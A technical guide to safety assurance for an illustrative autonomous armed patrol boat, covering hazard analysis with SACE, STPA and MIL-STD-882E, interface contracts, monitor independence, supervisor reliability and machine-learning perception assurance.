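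SACE has some large gaps. It covers a system only until it enters service, deals with single systems rather than groups, and assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. McDermid and colleagues concede that it doesn't specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. SCSC (2022), a British club of safety engineers, published comparable objectives for autonomous systems but did not yet judge them "proven through use". A project can therefore follow either document and still not know whether it has done enough.

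### Writing down where the boat can work

An operating domain has to be specific enough for someone to check the boat against it. An extract for the example boat might read as follows (all figures are illustrative):

- **Area:** the harbour approaches, in charted water at least 5 m deep
- **Weather:** waves up to 1.5 m and visibility of at least 1,000 m
- **Small craft:** any hull material, with or without a transponder, moving at up to 6 m/s
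- **Radio link:** interruptions of up to 10 seconds

An avoiding turn takes 14 seconds, so the boat can avoid a craft first detected at 300 m only if the two are closing at no more than 300 ÷ 14, or about 21 m/s. The boat itself travels at 15 m/s, which leaves the 6 m/s limit for a craft coming head-on.

In glare, detection range can drop to 150 m, which lowers the highest safe closing speed to 10.7 m/s. The 10 m/s speed cap suggested earlier is then enough only if the other craft is drifting. If the other craft is approaching at 6 m/s, the boat has to slow to 4.7 m/s (about 9 knots), and further still to allow a margin for error.

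How much detail to include in the domain is a matter of judgement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "walls" and "doors". A laser sensor may miss translucent ones, so the domain has to state the material. The same applies to "small craft", because radar may miss wooden hulls. But each added detail multiplies the number of combinations. Five sea states, four bands of visibility, six types of craft, four sun positions and three conditions of the radio link make 1,440 combinations, not counting how anything moves.

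### The safe operating concept

The safe operating concept states how the boat must behave, given its operating domain and the hazards. Its requirements describe behaviour that an observer outside the boat could see, and leave the choice of components for later. For example, it would include "the boat shall keep clear of other craft" but not "the camera shall detect hulls at 300 m".

Hawkins and colleagues suggest fixed sentence patterns to avoid ambiguity. For the example boat, two requirements could be:

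- While the sun is low and ahead, the boat shall keep its speed at or below 4.7 m/s.
- If the radio link is silent for more than 10 seconds, then the boat shall cancel every authorisation to fire.

The speed requirement creates a reduced operating domain, a tighter set of limits that applies in stated conditions. Designers can also keep the limits unchanged and remove a task. After a radar failure, for instance, the boat could patrol only at low speed in daylight, stop following suspicious craft, or both.

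There is no standard definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation on self-driving cars that offered three benchmarks: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won majority support. For a patrol boat, the duty holder or the risk acceptance authority has to choose a definition, preferably before the designers are committed to a design.

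### Finding the dangerous decisions

In phase 2 of SACE, analysts take each point at which the system chooses an action and compare the real surroundings with the world model. For example, when another craft may be ahead, the example boat's planner can hold course, slow down, turn or stop. If the craft is there but missing from the world model, holding course leads to a collision. If the world model contains a craft that doesn't exist, a sudden stop could put the boat in the path of a ferry behind it. Stopping in a narrow channel obstructs traffic even when the world model is perfect.

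The analysts then describe each dangerous case in a standard form that gives what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings, and its decision. One entry might be "the boat is on patrol, with a drifting craft on its path, and it holds course and speed". Hawkins and colleagues leave the faulty world model out of this description because it is only one possible cause. This is sensible because the same entry then covers glare, a broken camera and a bug in the planner.

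System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a complementary technique developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Unlike fault trees and other older techniques built around failed components, it can find accidents like the late detection in glare. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies an extended version to a highway driving system. STPA's drawback is its cost, which Kou and colleagues rate as high.

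An STPA starts with **losses**, the outcomes people want to avoid. For the example boat, these are death or injury, property damage, an unintended engagement, and harm to people the boat should have protected.

**Hazards.** Next come the states of the system that can lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. This is the boat's hazard list, which is illustrative:

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
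|---|---|
| The boat is too close to a craft, swimmer or fixed object to avoid it | Death or injury, damage |
| The boat runs autonomously outside its operating domain | Death or injury, damage |
| The boat lies stopped or adrift where it obstructs traffic | Death or injury, damage |
| The boat can move under power while people tow, refuel or arm it | Death or injury |
| The gun can fire at something that nobody has authorised | Unintended engagement, death or injury |
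| The gun can fire with bystanders or friendly forces in the line of fire | Death or injury |
| The gun can't fire when people need its protection | Harm to people under its protection |
| Fire or impact can reach the ammunition | Death or injury, damage |

**Control structure.** The analysts then draw a diagram of which people and components command which others, and what information comes back. A local commander sets the patrol area and the rules of engagement. The supervisor ashore can change the route, order a stop, authorise a target or withdraw that authorisation. On board, the planner sends commands through the safety monitor to the controller, which moves the rudder and throttle. Feedback goes from the sensors to the world model, and from there to the planner and the supervisor's display.

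In this diagram, the supervisor is a controller, like the planner, and acts on a mental picture that can be wrong. The arrows show that both depend on the same perception component, so a craft missing from the planner's data is usually missing from the supervisor's picture too. The supervisor is therefore a poor safeguard against missed detections unless the display also shows raw video or radar.

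**Unsafe control actions.** The next step in STPA is to check every command for four ways it can be unsafe. The table shows this check for one navigation command from the planner and one weapon command from the supervisor.

| Way of going wrong | Order to make an avoiding turn | Authorisation to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No turn although a craft is on the boat's path | No authorisation while an attacker closes on people the boat protects |
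| Given when unsafe | A turn towards a second craft or into shallow water | Authorisation against a fishing boat, or with a yacht behind the target |
| Too early or too late | A turn less than 14 seconds before impact | Authorisation that arrives after the target has surrendered |
| Too short or too long | A turn that ends before the boat is clear, or carries on into a ferry's path | Authorisation that stays in force after the situation has changed |

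**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise. A late turn might result from late detection, a planner that assumes 300 m of warning, or slow processing between detection and planning. The turn can also fail after a correct command, for example if the rudder sticks or the safety monitor wrongly rejects the command.

In a less obvious scenario for the weapon command, the supervisor sees a hostile speedboat, labelled track 12 on the display, and authorises fire. During the two seconds the command takes to cross the radio link, the speedboat passes close to a fishing boat and the tracking software swaps their labels. The gun receives a valid authorisation for track 12 and fires on the fishing boat. This is an unintended engagement, even though the supervisor's decision was sound and the order was valid. The system can prevent it by tying each authorisation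 to a position, a time and an image as well as a label, and by cancelling the authorisation if the track breaks or crosses another.

An STPA misses hazards that involve people or equipment left out of its diagram. If the analysts leave out the crew of a towing boat, they won't find the kind of accident that Reuters reported, in which an autonomous boat accelerated under tow. Kou and colleagues extend the diagram to cover development, so that the people who choose training scenes also count as controllers. Analysts using that diagram would also find the hazard created when a team trains the boat's detector mostly on pictures taken at midday.

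In phase 6 of SACE, once the components are known, analysts use a list of prompt words to look for subtler errors. "Part of", for example, leads them to ask what happens if the system detects only part of an object. The boat could detect a tug and its barge but not the cable between them, and steer through the gap.

### Grading the hazards under MIL-STD-882E

An American project has to grade each hazard under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), which has four severity classes. A Catastrophic mishap could cause death or permanent total disability, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A Critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A Marginal mishap could injure someone badly enough to make them miss a working day or cost at least $100,000,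 and anything less is Negligible.

There are five probability levels, plus "Eliminated" for hazards that the designers have removed. "Frequent" means likely to occur often in the life of one item, and "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
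| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

All eight hazards on the boat's list could kill someone, so they have to be ranked by probability, which is harder to estimate than severity. None can be rated below Medium unless the designers eliminate it.

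The standard also ranks remedies from best to worst: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding a protective device, adding a warning, and relying on procedures and training. For the glare problem, a software-enforced speed limit is better than an alarm ashore, which is better than a line in the operating manual. Projects should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for hazards that could kill.

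Software gets separate treatment. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's reason: software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". The standard instead classifies software by how much control it has over the hazard. Control category and severity give a criticality index, which sets the amount of analysis and testing, or "level of rigour". For a hazard that could kill, the scheme works like this:

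| Control category | What the software does | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anything else to step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | As above, without the code analysis |
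| 4. Influential | Provides information that an operator may use, but doesn't need to act on to prevent a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard | 5 | None specific to safety |

In the glare example, the supervisor and the radio link use up all 10 of the available seconds, so there is no time to step in. The boat's navigation software therefore can't be treated as semi-autonomous here, even though a supervisor can order a stop. It belongs in category 1 unless the safety monitor can detect the fishing boat independently. Even a good monitor would only move it to category 2, which requires the same work. The standard requires less work only if the project has several independent safeguards.

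A cautious reviewer would refuse to put the gun in category 3, even though a person must complete the command. That person relies on an identification from the same software, so the safeguards aren't independent.

According to slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, when a hazard's software tasks are incomplete, a fixed table sets its risk level. For an index of 1, the level is High, and the decision goes up to the service's acquisition executive.

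### The current edition and AI

In mid-2026, GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still listed 882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the active and most current edition. According to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), the change added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it. The Pentagon plan behind the change gave examples such as aborting a weapon after launch. The change is a good reason to list bystanders in the line of fire as a separate hazard for the example boat. The severity and probability classes stayed the same.

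Change 1 to the standard added nothing on AI. A speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference pointed out that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The Air Force was to prepare a new edition, 882F, if the Pentagon chose to keep the standard. The Department of Defense also points engineers to a separate safety guide for unmanned systems. Some specialists have tried to fill the gap on AI themselves, and DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) presents one attempt from US Army aviation.

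### Do probability classes mean anything for a learned detector?

A common objection is that the probability half of this scheme breaks down for learned components. The example boat's detector, for instance, misses the 300 m mark in 1 encounter out of 100. Suppose this average combines two very different rates (illustrative figures again): 15 in 100 when the boat heads into a low sun, as it did in a twentieth of the test encounters, and about 1 in 400 otherwise.

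The navy then moves the boat to an evening patrol, where half of all encounters are in glare. The boat has not changed, but the overall rate of late detections rises from 1 in 100 to nearly 8 in 100, or from one every 50 hours to one about every six and a half. The original rate depended as much on how often the tests included glare as on the detector.

The failures also aren't independent. Ten boats with the same detector will all miss the same kind of hull in the same light. Low failure rates are very hard to demonstrate. A thousand hours without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one every 330 hours.

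So the objection holds for any single reliability figure for the detector. It is weaker against the standard as a whole, which assigns the probability level to the mishap and doesn't require a reliability figure for software. Besides a detector failure, a collision requires another craft in the way, too much speed and no avoiding action by the other crew, and engineers can measure or limit some of these. The control category depends on the system's layout, which engineers can inspect.

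The level of rigour is a bigger problem. Analysing the code of written software can reveal what the program will do, but a trained network's code mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, and its behaviour depends on those numbers. A team could complete every task for index 1 and learn little about which boats the detector will miss. The team needs evidence about the training data and the trained model in place of those tasks, but 882E doesn't specify any such evidence.

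In the meantime, a project can use the probability classes if it grades each hazard separately for each important condition. The example boat would then have one entry for collision in clear weather and another for collision in glare. The person accepting the risk would see that the glare entry is much worse.

### When an opponent picks the scenarios

Nobody can list every scenario in open water, so the team needs a way to judge whether its list is good enough. Hawkins and colleagues recommend review by experienced people, simulation, and comparison with field records. Statistics can make that comparison more precise. If the boat has logged 1,000 encounters and 12 types of encounter have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next encounter is of an entirely new type at about 12 in 1,000. At two encounters an hour, the boat would meet a new type about once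 every 42 hours.

This works only if future encounters resemble past ones. An attacker who exploits the glare will face the 15-in-100 rate every time, so estimating how often the weakness will come up is pointless for hostile scenarios. The team should assume it will come up and check whether the remaining safeguards work.

The *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) from SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, recommends testing that will "deliberately search for and disprove safety assumptions". One way to do this is to use an optimisation program to choose the hostile craft's starting position, course and speed. The program simulates the encounter, records how close the two boats come, and adjusts its choices to bring them closer, repeating this thousands of times. Any collision it finds gives the team a new scenario, but finding none shows only that this search failed in this simulator.

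STPA offers a different kind of completeness. An attacker can invent endless tricks, but each can cause an accident through the boat's controls only by producing an unsafe command or stopping a safe one from working. The boat has a limited number of commands and STPA defines four ways each can go wrong, so reviewers can check the list of those failures line by line, though not the list of their causes.

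The search for dangerous scenarios can reasonably stop when every unsafe command has a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting how the enemy will trick the system, and when mock attackers who know the design have spent an agreed budget without getting past the safeguards. The project should also record its assumptions about the enemy, such as the number and speed of hostile boats. This is a working rule, as no accepted standard defines a sufficient list of scenarios against an intelligent opponent.

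### Leaving the domain with nobody to take over

If a squall reduces visibility to 200 m and cuts the radio link, the example boat is outside its operating domain and out of contact. Even a working link might not help much, because an operator would need time to take over. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over from an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily again.

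The boat first has to detect that it has left its operating domain. It may have no instrument that measures the domain's exact limit, so engineers choose a substitute that it can measure. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that treats its fastest wiper setting as the limit for heavy rain. The boat could estimate visibility from the distance at which its cameras can pick out charted buoys. Because such estimates are noisy and late, the working limit should be stricter than the real one, perhaps 1,300 m of visibility instead of 1,000 m. The boat should also need several minutes of good readings before it registers as back inside the domain, or it will flip between modes in patchy rain.

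It then follows a minimum risk strategy that the team has prepared in advance. Often the best plan is to get back inside the domain, but a boat can't always do that in a squall. Slowing down helps only up to a point. If the sensors now detect small craft at 80 m, the highest safe closing speed is 5.7 m/s, so a fishing boat approaching at 5 m/s leaves the example boat only 0.7 m/s. The example boat can no longer count on getting out of the way, so it has to make itself easy to avoid by using lights and sound signals and holding a steady position.

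The right response to a squall depends on where the boat is. In open water, it can hold its place against the wind. In a ferry lane, it should first move slowly out of the lane, accepting some risk of collision to avoid a larger one. Close to an enemy, the commander may prefer a slow return along a route stored before departure. These choices trade the safety of fishermen against the loss of a boat, and no accepted formula exists for making them. The commander and the duty holder should therefore agree on the order of preference before the boat sails.

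If the link is lost, the gun can receive no new authorisation to fire, and any existing one lapses after 10 seconds. After that, the gun cannot fire. This is acceptable for a patrol boat whose main job is to watch and warn, but not for a system that protects a crewed ship from missiles.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. The link may come back while visibility is still 200 m, and a supervisor under pressure may want to restart the patrol. Hawkins and colleagues say autonomous operation should never start outside the domain, so the software should refuse that order and offer remote control instead.

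## Divide the safety requirements among machine and people

The safe operating concept requires the example boat to keep clear of other craft, but no single team can meet that requirement. The perception team's software can detect a fishing boat, and the planning team's software can steer around it only if it is in the world model. The supervisor ashore can do a little of both, but slowly. Someone has to break the requirement into smaller ones, assign each to a team or a person, and check that meeting all of them is enough to keep the boat clear.

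### Requirements on understanding and on deciding

Researchers at York have separate methods for assuring an autonomous system's understanding and its decision-making. Safety Assurance of Understanding in Autonomous Systems (SAUS) deals with errors in the world model and how they lead to danger. Safety Assurance of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems (SADA) deals with decisions that are dangerous even when the world model is perfect. McDermid and colleagues use both methods to turn requirements on the whole system into separate requirements on understanding and decision-making.

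The dividing line is the point where the world model reaches the planner. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, point out that decision software has to treat the world model as the truth, because it has nothing else to check it against. SAUS therefore adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers devised for flows through pipes. Analysts take each item of information that the planner receives and apply ten prompt words to it. Five of the prompts might give these results for the boat (all figures are illustrative):

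| Prompt | Error in the world model | Requirement on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| No | A drifting dinghy is missing | Detect small craft of any hull material |
| Other than | An anchored fishing boat appears as a buoy | Treat any doubtful object as a crewed boat |
| Reverse | An approaching yacht appears to be moving away | Check the direction of travel against radar |
| Late | A craft appears at 150 m instead of 300 m | Report the current detection range |
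| Intermittent | A low boat vanishes behind each wave | Keep a lost track for 10 seconds |

Late and intermittent detection contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Until then it kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road.

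Many errors do no harm. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a Tesla display that shows a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which they think is unlikely to be hazardous. A Tesla that mistakes the moon for an amber traffic light is more worrying, because it might slow down in front of a driver who doesn't expect it. *The missing link* (2021) ties dangerous misperceptions to a particular scenario, to a wrong move by the vehicle and to the reactions of other road users. It also considers sequences of camera frames. One bad frame hardly matters on the boat, but several seconds of bad frames might.

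Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, tried the decision half on small robots that deliver packages in a university building, analysing each decision as in phase 2 of SACE. For a robot approaching a blind corner, their published extract lists 14 combinations of real surroundings, world model and chosen action. In one, the robot avoids the corner only by luck, because its world model doesn't contain the corner. The analysts marked that outcome as safe but based on a false understanding, and still attached a requirement to it.

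Some of the resulting requirements apply to the robot's software and others to the building. The decision software has to slow the robot to 0.25 m/s near a blind corner, and the understanding software has to recognise the corner. The building's management system has to enforce low speeds near permanent corners. The team found 32 requirements in all, three of them for the building. The navy could similarly ask the harbour authority to make small craft carry transponders, although an attacker won't comply.

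For comparison, Osborne and colleagues also ran a full HAZOP on the same robots. It filled 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is encouraging, but it comes from one indoor trial with no human oversight, and they don't claim that the result generalises. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Foundational research pillars* lists SAUS and SADA as research topics, whereas the Centre offers SACE and its guidance on machine-learning components as ready to use.

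For the boat, a SADA analysis would start from a world model with every craft in the right place. The planner could still make mistakes that a better camera wouldn't prevent, such as turning away from a fishing boat into the path of a ferry, or passing a dinghy so fast that the boat's wake swamps it.

The team usually has to revise its first division of the requirements during the project. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that UK defence guidance uses preliminary hazard analysis as an input to the initial system requirements, but SAUS works best once the team has chosen its sensors and type of learned model. Hawkins and colleagues add that a bought-in component may turn out not to meet the requirements assigned to it. The team then has to change the design and divide the requirements again, while keeping each one traceable to the behaviour of the whole boat.

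### Interface contracts

An interface contract states what a part assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. The parts fit together only if every assumption matches another part's guarantee or a limit in the operating domain. In the glare example, the planning team assumed more than the perception team had guaranteed.

Contracts for the boat might look like this (illustrative figures again):

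| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The boat is inside its operating domain and the lenses are clean | Craft in the world model by 300 m in 99 of 100 encounters; a report of the current detection range; data no more than 0.5 s old |
| Planner | The reported detection range is correct | A speed at which the boat can finish its turn within that range |
| Controller | Commands stay within the boat's physical limits | Rudder and throttle respond within 0.5 s |
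| Safety monitor | Its sensors work and there is room for the backup manoeuvre | The backup manoeuvre replaces an unsafe command |
| Supervisor | The alarm leaves at least 60 s, and no other boat needs attention | A decision to continue, stop or steer by remote control |
| Local commander | The forecast and equipment reports are accurate | The boat sails only in conditions within its domain |

With these contracts, the planner slows the boat when glare reduces the reported detection range. It no longer treats the sea as clear just because the world model shows open water.

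A guarantee about perception has to cover a craft's state and class as well as its existence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) separates the uncertainty about each. For the boat, "state" mostly means position and velocity. The 300 m acceptance test covered only existence. The contract also needs a limit on detections of craft that aren't there.

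Writing the contracts down also exposes a gap in the operating limits. At a closing speed of 21 m/s, the boat covers 300 m in 14.3 seconds, and the turn takes 14 seconds. That leaves 0.3 seconds, but perception and control together may take a full second. The team can either require detection at 315 m or cap the boat at 14 m/s wherever fast small craft are present.

Some assumptions concern physics. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must keep a sufficient distance from the car ahead. That distance depends on both cars' brakes and the friction of the road, so the project has to validate its assumptions about these and record them in the safety case. Similarly, the boat's 14-second turn time is based on an assumed weight. If a heavier gun increases it to 16 seconds, the planning and perception teams both need to know.

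Contracts are weaker for learned parts. An engineer can sometimes prove that conventional code meets its guarantee, but a learned part's guarantee of "99 in 100" holds only for the mix of conditions in the tests. A contract also can't cover a condition that nobody thought to write down.

### Sharing out the collision allowance

Suppose the person who accepts the risk will tolerate one collision in 100,000 hours at sea (every figure in this calculation is illustrative). Ten boats that each patrol for 5,000 hours a year would then have one collision every two years on average. At two encounters an hour, the tolerated rate is 5 collisions per million encounters.

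In simulation, the planner makes a decision that would cause a collision in 3 of every 10,000 encounters, which is 60 times the allowance. The safety monitor catches 99 of every 100 of those decisions. That leaves 3 collisions per million encounters, so the design appears to be comfortably below the allowance.

But the simulation supplied a correct world model. At sea, the planner and the monitor both get their information about small craft from the same cameras. In 1.1 of every 10,000 encounters, the cameras miss a craft that the boat would hit, so the planner holds its course and the monitor detects no problem. These misses, whose rate has to come from perception tests, add 110 collisions per million encounters.

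| Design | Planning errors the monitor misses | Craft nobody detects | Total per million | Compared with the allowance of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, with perfect cameras | 3 | 0 | 3 | Within it |
| Monitor that relies on the planner's cameras | 3 | 110 | 113 | About 23 times too high |
| The same, plus a separate radar for the monitor | 3 | 1.1 | 4.1 | Within it |

The second design would have a collision about every 4,400 hours, or more than one a year for each boat. Making the planner ten times better would lower the total only from 113 to 110.3. The separate radar is much more effective, even though it misses 1 in 100 of the craft that the cameras miss.

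The radar's miss rate of 1 in 100 has to hold for the craft that the cameras miss. Manufacturers are more likely to quote a rate for all craft, most of which are easy to detect. The cameras probably miss low wooden boats most often, and these also have faint radar echoes. If the radar misses 1 in 10 of the craft that the cameras miss, the total is 14 per million, nearly three times the allowance. The design can tolerate at most about 1 in 55. The team therefore has to test the radar on the cases where the cameras failed.

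The camera figure is much lower than the 1 in 100 late detections because most craft that the boat detects late aren't in its way. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) applies the same logic to cars, combining perception errors with the traffic situations in which they occur. The boat's calculation is a little pessimistic because it assumes the other crew won't get out of the way. That assumption seems right for a drifting boat whose crew may be asleep or hauling nets.

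### Which safeguards count as independent

A missed craft can make the planner and its monitor fail together, which is a common-cause failure. Multiplying two failure rates is valid only if the second rate still holds when the first safeguard has failed. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for two independent sensing channels in a car, instead of one that merges camera, radar and lidar. If each channel fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, both fail with probability 1 in 100 million. That figure would be hard to justify for a real boat, where a power cut or heavy spray can affect both channels.

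Copies of the same part are even worse, because Hawkins and colleagues point out that identical components given the same inputs will fail in the same way. Their remedies include separate development teams and different specifications, but they warn that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. Two detectors from different teams may still share a weakness if both were trained on the same harbour photographs.

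Engineers disagree about whether a monitor needs its own sensors. Hawkins and colleagues say it should be independent of the parts it checks but may take the same inputs. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor with a separate sensing channel, which watches for conditions known to degrade the learned component. It also reports another research group's objection that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's, so the monitor should use the same inputs. The main perception may be better on average, but the monitor matters most when that perception fails. The boat's radar is useful because it misses different craft from those the main perception misses.

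Software usually cleans up camera images before they reach a learned component. Fenn and colleagues warn against giving the monitor the same processed images. A fault in the clean-up software could then mislead both the monitor and the learned component, unless the team assures that software to the monitor's higher standard.

Aviation formalises this trade. In a typical scheme, the monitor must meet level A, the strictest of five levels of development rigour, while the complex function it watches only has to meet level C. For a learned function, Fenn and colleagues say the monitor must detect every failure in all operating conditions, and no failure of the function may disable the monitor. They think isolation could achieve the second condition but doubt whether the first is feasible. A project may also use a monitor or backup to relax a function's requirements only once. If the boat's designers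 relax the detector's requirements because a radar backs it up, they can't use the same radar to relax them again at a lower level of the design.

For the example boat, the rules might be:

| Pair of safeguards | What can defeat both | Count as independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and a monitor on the same cameras | Glare, dirty lenses, an unfamiliar hull | For planning errors only |
| Two cameras with the same detector | Anything the detector hasn't learned | No |
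| Cameras and the monitor's own radar | Power loss, heavy spray, low wooden hulls | Yes, at the rate measured on craft the cameras missed |
| Planner and a supervisor who sees only the boat's tracks | Any craft missing from the world model | For planning errors only, if there is time |
| Planner and a supervisor with raw video and radar | Glare, a lost link, too little time | Only in slow encounters, at a measured rate |

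### The supervisor as a safeguard

A human supervisor's failure rate depends on how much time is left and what else the supervisor is doing, so the calculation can't treat the supervisor as one more safeguard with a fixed success rate, such as nine times in ten.

In 3 encounters per million, the planner errs and the monitor misses the error. Suppose 4 in 10 of these develop too quickly for anyone ashore to help, and a supervisor with one boat misses 1 in 10 of the rest. Human backup then fails in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%, of these encounters, which leaves about 1.4 failures per million. If the same supervisor has four boats and misses 4 in 10, human backup fails in 64% of them, which leaves about 1.9 per million. These rates are invented, and a project would have to measure its own with real operators on realistic shifts. The failure rate would rise further if a squall left all four boats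 needing help at once.

Molloy and McDermid argue that it is neither reasonable nor ethical to expect a driver to supervise a car that keeps itself in lane. People can't easily predict where a learned system will fail, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight. Molloy and McDermid note that varying configurations contributed to the fatal 2017 accident of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. McDermid and colleagues suggest that sharing control between person and machine may be riskier than fuller autonomy, because supervision and handover are difficult. They recommend analysing which functions to give to each.

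For the boat, that analysis would probably leave the turn to avoid a collision to the machine and give people the decisions that allow minutes or hours, such as where to patrol and whether to sail. Even without the supervisor, the collision total of 4.1 is within the allowance, so the designers can treat any help from ashore as extra margin. They can't do the same with the gun, because a person must authorise the target and a mistaken authorisation can lead directly to an unintended engagement. That person needs enough time and a source of information other than the software's label.

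### Separate modules or a single learned model

All of this assumes a boat built from separate modules, with a world model that engineers can inspect between perception and planning. Developers can instead train a single model that takes in sensor data and outputs steering commands or a planned path.

The argument for doing so is better performance. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-driving cars, describes the interfaces between modules as brittle. Perception teams may improve detection scores that have little to do with good driving, and the planner works from a summary that leaves out information in the sensor data. On the boat, a line of floats marking a fishing net might not fit any category in the world model. A single model could learn to steer around it if the training data contained enough examples.

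This design makes failures harder to trace. Without a separate world model, engineers cannot apply the split between SAUS and SADA or check a contract between perception and steering. After a collision, investigators might be unable to tell whether the model failed to detect the other craft or detected it and steered badly. Fenn and colleagues add that a single channel inherits all the safety requirements of the function it performs. They know of no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components, and consider such a design unlikely to be acceptable where the safety requirements are moderate or high.

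On the example boat, a single model without a monitor would have to meet the whole allowance of 5 collisions per million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence in sea trials would take about 600,000 encounters without a collision, or 300,000 hours. Showing that a radar misses no more than 1 in 100 craft takes about 300 successful detections in a row. Dividing the system into modules therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, although the team still has to show that the modules' failure rates combine as the calculation assumes.

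The contrast is less sharp than it used to be. Guan and colleagues point out that many current end-to-end systems keep internal maps, object lists or predicted movements, and train them together to improve the final plan. Engineers can inspect some of these, which helps with debugging. But even if an internal map shows a fishing boat, the steering output may not depend on it. Guan and colleagues also list safety assurance at runtime among the field's open problems, and warn that a close match to recorded human driving is limited evidence of safety.

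A reasonable compromise for the patrol boat is to let a single learned model propose routes and a conventional monitor with its own radar reject them. The monitor has to catch nearly every dangerous proposal, including those made because the model missed a craft. If the model is unsafe in 4 of 10,000 encounters for any reason, the monitor may miss no more than 1 in 80 of those dangerous proposals. The learned model should play no part in controlling the gun, because the boat has to tie each authorisation to a particular target, which requires a world model in which people can identify individual targets.

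## Build and check the perception system

The example boat's perception team has promised that the world model will include 99 of every 100 craft by the time they are 300 m away. Part of the perception software is learned, so the team can't check that promise by reading the code. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's companion to SACE for learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages and applies them to a car's stop-sign detector. As in SACE, each stage adds to the safety case, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a result is poor.

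### What AMLAS asks of a small-craft detector

Stage 1 defines what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, whatever technology it uses. The stop-sign detector must detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames within 80 m, report false signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. Whether these limits are adequate depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false sign every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if later software requires consistent detections across several frames. The boat's detector similarly needs limits on false detections of craft and on position errors, as well as the 300 m target.

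Stage 2 turns these limits into quantities that developers can train and test against, for example by converting metres to pixels. If the boat's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a 5 m fishing boat lying side-on at 300 m is about 28 pixels long (illustrative figures). The team also needs robustness requirements, which list the conditions in which performance has to hold. For the stop sign, these are four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the team is supposed to collect samples of every viable one.

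In stage 3, the team writes requirements for the data and then collects them. Paterson and colleagues use four criteria, which might look like this for the boat:

| Criterion | Meaning | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble what the system will encounter | Images come from the boat's own type of camera, at its real height above the water |
| Completeness | The data cover the conditions in the robustness requirements | Every hull type appears in low sun, in rain and among waves |
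| Accuracy | The labels and processing are correct | Each box encloses the whole hull, including any part behind a wave |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Wooden dinghies are as numerous as ferries |

The team then needs three separate datasets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which people outside the development team collect and manage. If images are divided between the sets at random, the sets can be too similar for a fair test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, which a random split puts in both training and test data. For the boat, all the frames from one encounter should stay in one set.

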